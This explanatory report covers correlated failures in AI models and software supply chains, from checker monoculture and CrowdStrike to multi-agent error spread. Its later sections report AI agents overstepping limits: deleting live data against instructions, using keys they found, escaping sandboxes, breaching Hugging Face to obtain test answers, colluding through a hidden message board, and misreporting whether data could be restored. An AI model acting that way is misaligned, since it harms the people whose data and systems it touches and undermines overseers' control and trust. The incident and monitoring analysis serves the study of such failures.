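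The average of several forecasts is usually better than a single one, because independent errors partly cancel out. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested copies of the same model and found a correlation of 0.68, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4. A simulated market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. That difference is within the margin of error, but the nine additional agents brought no visible benefit.

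Spiro also examined whether human forecasters had picked up the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he compared the community's forecast from before the launch with one from at least two months after it. The forecasts had moved towards the models' estimates, but they had also moved towards the truth. After adjusting for that, Spiro detected no influence from the models.

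This is weak evidence that people resist AI errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are much better forecasters than most people who consult a chatbot, and their joint forecasts were considerably more accurate than those of any of the three models. People in an office where nobody knows the answer would be less likely to reject a shared error.

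The human forecasters may also have had some of the same biases to begin with. Before ChatGPT's release, the topics on which they were overconfident closely matched those on which the models were, though the comparison covered only five. Spiro attributes this to the models learning the biases from human writing. If so, a person reviewing a model's answer may accept an error because it already seems plausible to them.

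### How much does a second checker help?

Many companies use one AI model to check another's work, but if both models have learned the same error, the checker will mark it as correct. Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges of answers from 39 others and found that every judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself, even after they adjusted for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's larger Llama model. The Llama model was the better of the two, scoring 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test against the smaller Qwen's 41%.

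Reliability engineers estimate the effect of shared failures with the beta-factor model. Suppose each of two checkers fails in a share q of cases, and a share β of those failures affects both at once. The rest are independent. The chance that both fail is

P = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If two checkers each miss 1% of errors independently, both fail in 0.01% of cases. If a tenth of each checker's misses are shared, both fail in 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)², or about 0.11%, of cases, which is almost 11 times as often. The table shows how often every checker fails per million cases, assuming that a shared failure affects them all.

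| Share of failures in common (β) | Two checkers | Three checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 198 | 101 |
| 10% | 1,081 | 1,001 |
| 50% | 5,025 | 5,000 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A third checker helps a lot if failures are independent, but makes little difference once a tenth of them are shared. At that point, halving each checker's failure rate helps more, cutting joint failures from 1,081 to about 520 with only two checkers.

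Kim and colleagues' figure of 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is not a value of β, which concerns how often they are wrong together. Suppose each model makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. If both are wrong in ten cases and give the same wrong answer in six, the figure is 60%. If both are wrong in the same 100 cases and give the same wrong answer in 60, the figure is still 60%, even though there are ten times as many joint failures.

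An organisation can estimate β by running both checkers on past cases with known answers. If each checker failed on 100 of 10,000 cases, they would be expected to fail together on about one case if their failures were independent, and on about 11 if a tenth of their failures were shared. At the same failure rate, a test with 1,000 cases would be too small, because the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 1.1. The cases should also resemble the checkers' real work, since two models might share few errors on invoices but many on medical notes.

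Using the same model twice is likely to be much worse. If the correlation of 0.68 between copies of a model also held for two checkers that each fail 1% of the time, they would fail together in about 0.68% of cases. This is only a rough indication, because the copies in that experiment were forecasting and were wrong far more than 1% of the time.

### When a shared error starts to spread

If 1,000 pharmacies use a model that confuses two medicines, and each pharmacy receives a prescription for one of them every 100 days, the model makes about ten mistakes a day across the country, or more than 3,600 a year. These mistakes could seriously harm patients, but they happen in different places at different times, and a mistake in one pharmacy doesn't cause a mistake in another.

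Now suppose the same model also reads safety notices and orders stock. A manufacturer recalls one batch of a medicine, and the model misreads the notice as a withdrawal of the whole product. That morning, each of the 1,000 pharmacies automatically orders 20 extra packs of the only substitute. Wholesalers have 8,000 spare packs but receive orders for 20,000. Hospitals and pharmacies that have never used the model then run short as well. The common-cause failure has become a cascade, because it affects organisations that don't have the flaw.

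The errors spread in the second case because one event triggered them all at once, the model could act on them, and the orders drew on the same limited stock. Changing any of these conditions would help. If pharmacists had been required to approve each order, some would probably have checked with the manufacturer before the stock ran out. Business Quarter similarly distinguishes systems that produce information for review from those that can start transactions or change records. Financial markets can meet all three conditions when traders' models react in the same way to the same news.

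Scattered errors are less sudden but can be harder to find. Each pharmacy sees only one or two a season, so somebody has to compare cases from many organisations. According to Cueto, Zurich's study predicts that patterns will emerge from insurance claims, complaints, lawsuits and regulators' actions, but these can take months or years. The model's developer could find the fault sooner if pharmacies reported errors to it in a common format.

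The study also suggests watching the insurance market for signs that AI risks are becoming unmanageable, such as higher premiums, lower limits on cover and new exclusions. Cueto cites a Reuters report from August 2026 that insurers including QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI rather than excluding it. That is only mildly reassuring, because insurers can underestimate correlated errors too. Their customers may look like separate risks until the same mistake leads to claims from all of them.

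## How fast do faulty updates and compromised software spread?

A software update can put the same flaw on millions of computers in about an hour. This is usually a common-cause failure, because the publisher sends everyone the same file. Compromised software can also spread in a chain, when malicious code on a developer's computer gets into the programs they publish. Detailed public records of many of these incidents show how long people took to notice the fault, withdraw the software and repair the damage.

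### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells software that watches company computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows computers a small file of new detection rules, and the computers that loaded it crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, which works out to about 109,000 a minute. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*, 2024), but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

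The crash happened because the new rules referred to 21 pieces of information, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program had never needed to read it. The new rules made the program read that position, which was past the end of its list. The tool for checking new rules also expected 21 inputs, so it approved the file, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

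In most programs, such an error would crash only that program. CrowdStrike's software runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so its failure stopped the whole computer.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules bypassed these precautions and went to every connected computer at once, because customers need protection from new attacks quickly. A bank that deliberately ran an older version could therefore still receive the faulty file.

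The file was released just after midnight in New York, which limited the damage in America because computers that connected after 05:27 UTC never received it. A midday release would probably have hit many more American offices.

Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that already had it. CrowdStrike's software loads early whenever Windows starts, so that it can catch malware that does the same. At each restart, an affected computer read the faulty file again and crashed, usually before a corrected file could arrive. Some computers recovered after repeated restarts. On many others, someone had to start the machine in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand, and encrypted disks also required a long recovery key. At 15 minutes per repair, fixing 8.5 million computers would have taken more than two million hours. CrowdStrike reported on 29 July, almost 11 days after the release, that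 about 99% of the usual number of machines were online.

Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at $500 million. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals whose networks they examined. They could not confirm that CrowdStrike's file caused every fault, and the company disputed the study.

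### Code that nobody knew they had

Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to record their activity, was much harder to find than CrowdStrike's software, which customers knew they used. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba privately reported a flaw in Log4j that could let outsiders take control of a computer. The flaw, later called Log4Shell, had been there since 2013. It became public on 9 December 2021, and Log4j's volunteer maintainers released a fix the next day, followed by several more because the first was incomplete.

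Many organisations used Log4j without choosing it, because it came inside other software. Google counted more than 17,000 affected Java packages, about 4% of the main public collection. In an earlier, broader count, over 80% of affected packages depended on Log4j only indirectly, most of them through about five layers of other packages. Each layer can delay the repair, because its maintainer may have to release a new version before the next layer's maintainer can. If each layer took ten days, a fix would take 50 days to pass through five.

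The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the flaw, predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. One federal department had already spent 33,000 hours responding to the flaw. But the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure using it. The number of systems with a flaw is therefore a poor predictor of how many will suffer serious harm.

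### A login half a second too slow

XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing files, is part of many versions of the Linux operating system. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began helping in 2021, won Collin's trust and gained the right to publish new versions. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor, hidden code that could have given an outsider control of affected computers.

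Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing unrelated software when he noticed that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March, 34 days after the first malicious release. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test and early-release versions of Linux, whose publishers quickly withdrew it. If Freund had ignored the delay, the backdoor might have entered the stable versions that run a large share of the world's servers.

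XZ Utils was a chokepoint because so much software relied on it, and so was Collin's position as its maintainer. No organisation that depended on his work had arranged for a second trusted person to check it. Freund could investigate because the software was open, but the discovery still depended on one engineer who happened to care about a half-second delay.

### Compromises that spread from developer to developer

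In September 2025, malicious code spread by itself through npm, the main public collection of packages for the JavaScript programming language. When a developer installed an infected package, the code searched for that developer's publishing credentials and used them to infect the developer's other packages. Anyone who installed one of those could then spread the code in the same way. Researchers reported about 40 infected packages on 15 September, and GitHub, which owns npm, eventually removed more than 500. Part of that increase came from investigators finding older infections, so the increase overstates how quickly the code spread.

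The spread factor R of such a chain depends on how many packages each victim can publish and how many other publishers install them. Its step time depends on how often people and automatic systems install new versions. Nobody has to approve each step, so a chain can grow while the packages' owners are asleep.

A compromise in March 2026 followed a similar route into AI software. LiteLLM is a library that lets one program use models from many companies, and its developers used a security scanner called Trivy. Attackers compromised Trivy, used it to obtain credentials for publishing LiteLLM, and released two malicious versions that stole passwords and access keys. PyPI, the public collection of Python packages, received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the release and blocked the versions after 2 hours and 32 minutes, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). By then, people and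 automatic systems had downloaded them more than 119,000 times.

That total is higher than the 46,996 downloads that Willison (2026) quoted the day after the attack, because the earlier count covered only 46 minutes. Neither figure is a count of victims, because one company's automated systems can download the same package many times a day.

LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute. During the attack, the malicious versions averaged about 780 a minute, from which PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of installations automatically took the latest version. The rest were pinned, meaning the developer had specified an exact version. The official ready-made installation of LiteLLM was also pinned, so its users were not affected, according to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*.

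Luck also played a part in this discovery. Researchers at the company FutureSearch were using an add-on for Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor, and the add-on had installed LiteLLM without their asking. The malicious code had a bug that used up all the computer's memory. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) points out that the code would otherwise have run silently. Better-written malware could have remained available for much longer.

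### A race to install the fix

PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). News of the flaws leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and other organisations temporarily limited access to their sites as a precaution.

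By 26 October, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys. SC Media UK reported no mass attacks by then. Most of the visible disruption until then came from precautions, and it is hard to say how much damage they prevented.

The episode shows why a staged rollout is hard to use for an urgent security fix. Testing the fix on a few websites first may reveal a fault, but it leaves the other sites vulnerable in the meantime. Installing it everywhere at once closes the security hole sooner, but repeats CrowdStrike's mistake if the fix is faulty.

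### Four outages in five days

In November 2026, many people began to suspect that this rush to install fixes was causing failures. A Microsoft outage on Thursday 12 November cut off Outlook email, the Teams meeting service and the AI assistant Copilot. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the country on Friday. On Monday, JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing transactions and United Airlines delayed departures.

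Microsoft attributed its global Outlook outage to a dormant bug in a change that began rolling out in July (Spiker, *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, 2026). The change had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's tests missed the bug because they used less powerful machines and a different mix of traffic. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes three conditions that together exposed the bug: maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the servers that handle email connections, and North American use was at its daily peak. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the others, and at the worst point more than 80% were unresponsive. Email was down for almost 24 hours, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

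The FAA's ground stop began with a new router, a device that directs network traffic, at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports what the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December. Technicians had failed to install the router on 21 October. On 13 November a technician forced the installation through despite a configuration problem linked to a flaw in the fibre-optic line. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, and the flood spread across the network.

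The flood amounted to about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). That load destabilised the FAA's ageing hardware, though modern equipment could handle it easily. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and the trouble affected both main and backup lines. Flights resumed after 4 hours and 45 minutes, once the contractor L3Harris had blocked the El Dorado site and another in Texas. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations, though it did not attribute all of them to the ground stop.

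JPMorgan Chase blamed the delays on a software bug in its on-premises hardware. Customers of other banks also reported problems, but JPMorgan said those banks' transactions were slow only when JPMorgan was the other party. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) reported in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* that Zelle, a payment network shared by the big American banks, was working normally even though some payments through it were late. Transactions were back to normal by Monday evening. United resolved its problem the same day and described it only as a technology issue.

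### Did AI cause the November outages?

There were two main theories about AI's role. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, suggested that AI systems that write and change code could be contributing. The more common theory was that AI finds security flaws so quickly that companies install fixes without enough testing.

There is some evidence for the second theory. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched fixes to the bank outages and to one at the National Security Agency. Forlini also cites a Washington Sun report that bank chief executives and the agency had told Congress the same. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. In an interview described in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech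 Outages* (Barmann, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that fear of attacks was forcing the company to release fixes almost instantly, with less testing than before. Companies used to install fixes at weekends, when fewer people would notice a failure, but now they often do it midweek.

The number of fixes alone could cause more outages. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). If each fix had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage would be about 6% with 60 fixes and about 70% with 1,200, even if engineers tested each fix as carefully as before. The real figures would differ because companies combine many fixes in one update, but the chance would still rise with the number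 of fixes.

Still, hurried fixes don't explain the two largest outages well. Microsoft's bug had been in service since July, so a hurried fix in November can't have introduced it. The FAA's failure began with a hardware installation, three weeks after an earlier attempt had failed. The evidence is stronger for the banks. Their chief executives reportedly blamed fixes when they spoke to Congress, and a faulty fix could have introduced the bug that JPMorgan described. However, several of the outside experts who blamed hurried fixes run companies that sell security or AI products.

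For *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, Walker (2026) interviewed sceptics of a link between the outages. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, saw little in common between the incidents and called cascading failures a decades-old problem that had nothing to do with AI-written code. The security expert Bruce Schneier said people tend to see patterns in coincidences. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress there was no indication that the outages were linked.

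Downdetector received nearly six million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But it recorded three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the usual five. If major outages happened at random at the usual rate, three or more would fall in a given week about 11% of the time, so a week like that is weak evidence of a common cause. We also can't tell from the number of outages whether AI contributed to any of them.

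David Woods, a professor emeritus at Ohio State University who studies how complex systems fail, warned more broadly that organisations push systems to run faster and cheaper while removing cross-checks, tests and other safeguards. His warning fits the FAA's case better than either theory about AI. On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told a Senate subcommittee that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and monitored the network inadequately, and that his department should have supervised the company better (ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026)).

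These findings are not final. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre, while the router's maker says the device worked as the installer had configured it. Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring. AI played no part in the failure according to any of these accounts.

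### What made some incidents spread faster?

Times in the table run from the release of the faulty code or the start of the outage, unless a cell gives another starting point.

| Incident | Trigger | Route | Reach | Detection | Fix or withdrawal | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log4Shell, 2021 | Flaw in a library | Indirect dependencies | Over 17,000 packages | About 8 years | About 2 weeks after the private report | Possibly a decade or more |
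| XZ Utils, 2024 | Malicious maintainer | New Linux versions | Mainly test versions | 34 days | Began within a day of the warning | No figure |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty rules file | Automatic update | 8.5 million computers | Within 78 minutes | 78 minutes | About 11 days for 99% |
| npm, 2025 | Stolen credentials | Developer to developer | Over 500 packages | About a day | Several days | No figure |
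| LiteLLM, 2026 | Stolen credentials | New package versions | Over 119,000 downloads | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min | No figure |
| PHP, 2026 | Two flaws | Software already on websites | Unknown share of PHP sites | No figure | 21 October | No figure |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Dormant bug and heavy load | Traffic moving between servers | Over 80% of email gateway servers | Within about an hour | About a day | Almost 24 hours for email |
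| FAA, 2026 | Router installation | Flood of messages | 17 of 22 centres | No figure | 4 h 45 min | Disruption through the weekend |
| JPMorgan, 2026 | Software bug | Payments between banks | Customers of several banks | No figure | Same day | Same day |

CrowdStrike's file spread fastest because it went out automatically to all connected customers at once. The software's deep access to each computer made the damage severe and the repair slow. Recovery took about 200 times as long as withdrawing the file.

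Log4Shell, by contrast, was a flaw in Log4j, a library that had spread over years as developers built it into their products. The emergency began when the flaw became public. Indirect dependencies slowed the response, because companies first had to find out where they were using Log4j.

A staged rollout would probably have caught CrowdStrike's fault, which crashed computers almost immediately. It is much less useful against a fault like Microsoft's, which caused no trouble for months, until the conditions that triggered it occurred together.

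Waiting before installing new software has a similar limitation. PyPI recommends a delay, for example three days. That would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM, and also those of the Telnyx package, which were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. It would not have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor, which went unnoticed for more than a month. A delay would also hold back urgent fixes, so PyPI advises developers to make exceptions for them. If everyone waits, some faults may not be found until the waiting period ends. The LiteLLM attack was discovered only because somebody had installed a malicious version.

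### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

If an application uses a base model through an API and doesn't fix the version, the model can change even faster than CrowdStrike's rules did, because customers don't have to download anything. Providers can release a new version gradually, but a small trial may miss a fault that users rarely encounter or one that they enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

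Undoing such an update is also easier, because the faulty model runs on the provider's machines rather than the customer's. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version, no customer had to repair a computer. But withdrawing a model doesn't correct errors already in payments or records. The model itself has no deep access to a customer's systems, so the harm depends on what the application lets it do.

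Models that people download from a site such as Hugging Face behave more like Log4j. A flaw in one spreads as developers copy and adapt the model, usually over weeks or months. But some programs fetch the newest version whenever they start, unless their developers have specified an exact one. A bad release could reach programs that fetch the newest version within hours, as the malicious LiteLLM versions did.

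Add-ons for AI agents come closest to meeting all the conditions for fast spread. Many update automatically, and some run on their maker's servers, where the maker can change them for every user at once. They often have access to the user's files, accounts and passwords. They also bring in other packages the user never chose, as the Cursor add-on did with LiteLLM. Staged rollouts are probably less common among small developers than at large companies, though nobody seems to have measured this.

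Companies use LiteLLM partly to avoid depending on one model provider, since it makes switching easier. But it may hold the access keys for every provider they use, so a compromise can expose all the keys at once. A company with three alternative models may then have to shut off all three while it replaces the keys.

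## How can an AI agent carry a failure from one system to another?

An AI agent can act on its own mistakes, whereas the mistakes of a model that only answers questions do harm only if somebody acts on them. An agent that misreads a figure can make a payment, delete a file or message a customer before anyone has seen the error. To do these things, it needs access to other systems, such as a mailbox, a database or the company's bank account, and a failure can spread to each of them.

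An AI agent can pick up errors from systems it has permission to read, and pass them on if it also has permission to write, send or pay. An agent that reads eight systems but can't change or contact anything can't spread an error further. Suppose instead that it can change all eight, and that each has a one-in-four chance of failing when the agent makes a certain mistake. The spread factor R for this step is then 8 × 0.25, or 2. If the agent could change only three of the systems, R would be 0.75.

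### One misread price, four companies

In an invented example, a restaurant chain's AI purchasing agent buys olive oil from a wholesaler. A five-litre tin costs €24, and the price list also gives the price per litre, €4.80. The agent mistakes the €4.80 for the price of a tin. The chain has told it to stock up when a price falls by more than half, so it orders 6,000 tins instead of the usual 600.

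| Time | What happens | Permission that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent orders 6,000 tins | The agent may place orders |
| 09:01 | The wholesaler's software reserves all 4,000 tins in stock and shows the oil as sold out | It may accept orders from known customers |
| 09:02 | The same software orders 5,000 tins from a producer | It may restock |
| 09:04 | The agent pays a 50% deposit of €72,000 | The agent may pay known suppliers |
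| 09:10 | The producer's software books two lorries from a haulage firm | It may book transport |
| 12:30 | An accountant at the restaurant chain notices the payment | |

The mistake changes records at three other companies within ten minutes, and the software at all three works as its owners intended. Cancelling the order at 12:30 doesn't undo everything, because the wholesaler has turned other restaurants away all morning and the haulage firm may have refused another job.

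Where a check sits affects how far an error spreads. If the agent had compared the invoice with the price it expected, it would have kept the €72,000, but the wholesaler's and producer's software would already have reacted to the order. A limit on order size would have stopped the error at 09:00.

### Coding agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had told it to change nothing for the time being, but it deleted a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. His instruction had not removed any of the agent's permissions, so it could still change the database. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones.

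In April 2026, a failure at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, also disrupted the firms that used it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that a coding agent (Cursor, running a Claude model) ran into a login problem in a test system and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent used an access key it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, but the hosting company, Railway, gave such keys much broader permissions. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live data along with the backups stored in the same place. Rental firms then had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data.

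In December 2025, a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers their costs was disrupted for 13 hours in one region of China. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to delete and rebuild the environment. Amazon blamed user error, saying the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Both accounts can be true, since a person left the permissions in place and the agent used them.

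These cases became public because somebody complained or a journalist found out, so they can't show how common such accidents are. Nobody has published a count of how often coding agents delete live data. But the PocketOS case shows that a list of the permissions a company has granted an agent doesn't cover everything the agent can do, because it may also use any key it can find.

### Unintended actions on real websites

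On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

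The false tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on a server that had a basic flaw, reached data behind a paywall or access check, or got around the limits of its page-fetching tool. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, and describes the real-world impact as minimal. The company responded by cutting off web access in its internal tests, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

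Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that one model published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 outside systems in the roughly one hour before it was removed. This is the clearest example in these reports of one agent's action reaching many systems at once.

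Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set that also had internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident in that set, which had gone unnoticed since January. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. One partner had built the tests in all four cases, so evaluations that looked separate all depended on that partner's work.

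### The breach of Hugging Face

The largest known incident also began as a test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The agents had fewer safeguards than the models OpenAI sells, and they worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without internet access. But they could fetch software from an internal package store that was connected to the internet.

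OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to earlier training runs. On 12 May an agent left a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file. As more agents found such notes and replied, the store became a message board. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet through the store. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the store and took it down. OpenAI's engineers rebuilt it, wiping the messages, but the agents had a new board by 8 July.

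Some agents then went online to look for the answers to their tasks. One took control of an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left exposed. Another found already public credentials for the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agents used these credentials and some previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds over four and a half days. The agents went from a first foothold to control of several server clusters in under 13 hours (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). An outside review by the evaluation group METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and that about 1,200 had exchanged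 more than 70,000 messages and files (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, while agents were gaining control of one of its research clusters. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and, as Willison recounts, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the break-in. OpenAI did not realise until then that the two events were part of the same incident.

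An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and the internet access in late May, about 54 days before the alarm. The people who handled the July outage didn't know what those signs meant. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

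### Why did it stop there?

Many AI products contain models or data from Hugging Face, so a harmful change there could have reached developers around the world. But the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets and confirms that its published software packages were clean.

One reason is that the agents wanted test answers, and the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to such tests. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the cloud systems, they asked for a simulation of it. This behavior is not much of a safeguard, because a different task could have given the agents a reason to change or delete things.

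Access controls also helped. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they refused 84 operations, and although the agents gained permission to change some software, no unauthorised change reached users. Hugging Face then revoked the stolen credentials and closed the flaws. OpenAI (2026) identified only four accounts on four other services that its models had used in the incident. The models used two of these accounts only to read data.

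An outage at Hugging Face would have done limited harm, since a model that a company has already downloaded keeps working when the site is down. An altered model would have been more dangerous, because programs that always fetch the newest version would have downloaded it.

Hugging Face still had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, partly because its engineers couldn't always tell malicious code from harmless test material that the agents had left behind (Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*). Defenders can also lose their analysis tool during an incident if they rely solely on another company's model. The engineers had planned to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but those models' safety rules blocked much of the work, so they had to switch to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

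### How agents mislead one another

OpenAI's account describes a bad decision passing from one agent to another. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's real systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents refused to take part after reading the same board, and some objected to particular tactics.

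*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), from Australia's Gradient Institute, explains why such errors spread. An agent can be excellent at one task and fail without warning at a similar one. A human colleague might question a strange result, but an agent typically accepts it and builds on it, as does the next agent in the chain.

The institute describes five further ways a group of agents can fail. Agents may misunderstand each other's messages, share a blind spot because they run on the same model, or agree with each other instead of checking. They may also misjudge what another agent knows, or pursue goals that conflict.

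Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sorts failures among AI agents by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, and agents with different goals can come into conflict. Agents can also collude, cooperating where people need them to stay independent. OpenAI's agents did this when they pooled their work across tests that each was supposed to take alone.

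### Do groups spread errors or correct them?

A chain of AI agents can weaken or amplify errors, and experiments have begun to measure which effect is stronger. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) measures the ratio of false content at each point in a chain to the amount at the point before. The chain weakens errors if the ratio is below one and amplifies them if it is above one. Even small changes compound over several handovers. If each of four handovers leaves 80% of the false content, about 41% remains at the end, but if each adds 20%, the amount roughly doubles.

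The shape of the group matters too. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked the share of a group that had taken up an error. Errors soon filled groups in which most agents were connected or one hub passed messages to the rest, and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) treats the problem with the mathematics of epidemics. In a simple model of this type, an error spreads at first if

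βλ / δ > 1

β is the chance per round that an agent picks up the error from one connected agent that has it, and δ is the chance that an agent with the error drops it. λ, the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections, describes how well connected the group is. The next figures are for ten agents, with invented values of β = 0.1 and δ = 0.25.

| Arrangement of ten agents | λ | βλ / δ | Result |
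|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent reads every other | 9 | 3.6 | The error spreads quickly |
| One hub connected to nine others | 3 | 1.2 | The error spreads slowly |
| A ring, each agent reading two others | 2 | 0.8 | The error dies out |

One agent's error can spread through a very large group. In a 2024 simulation called Agent Smith, up to a million agents chatted in random pairs, and one tampered image in a single agent's memory affected nearly all of them after 27 to 31 rounds. Each affected agent could reach at most one other per round, so reaching a million agents would have taken at least 20 rounds. The researchers had designed the image to spread, so ordinary mistakes should spread more slowly.

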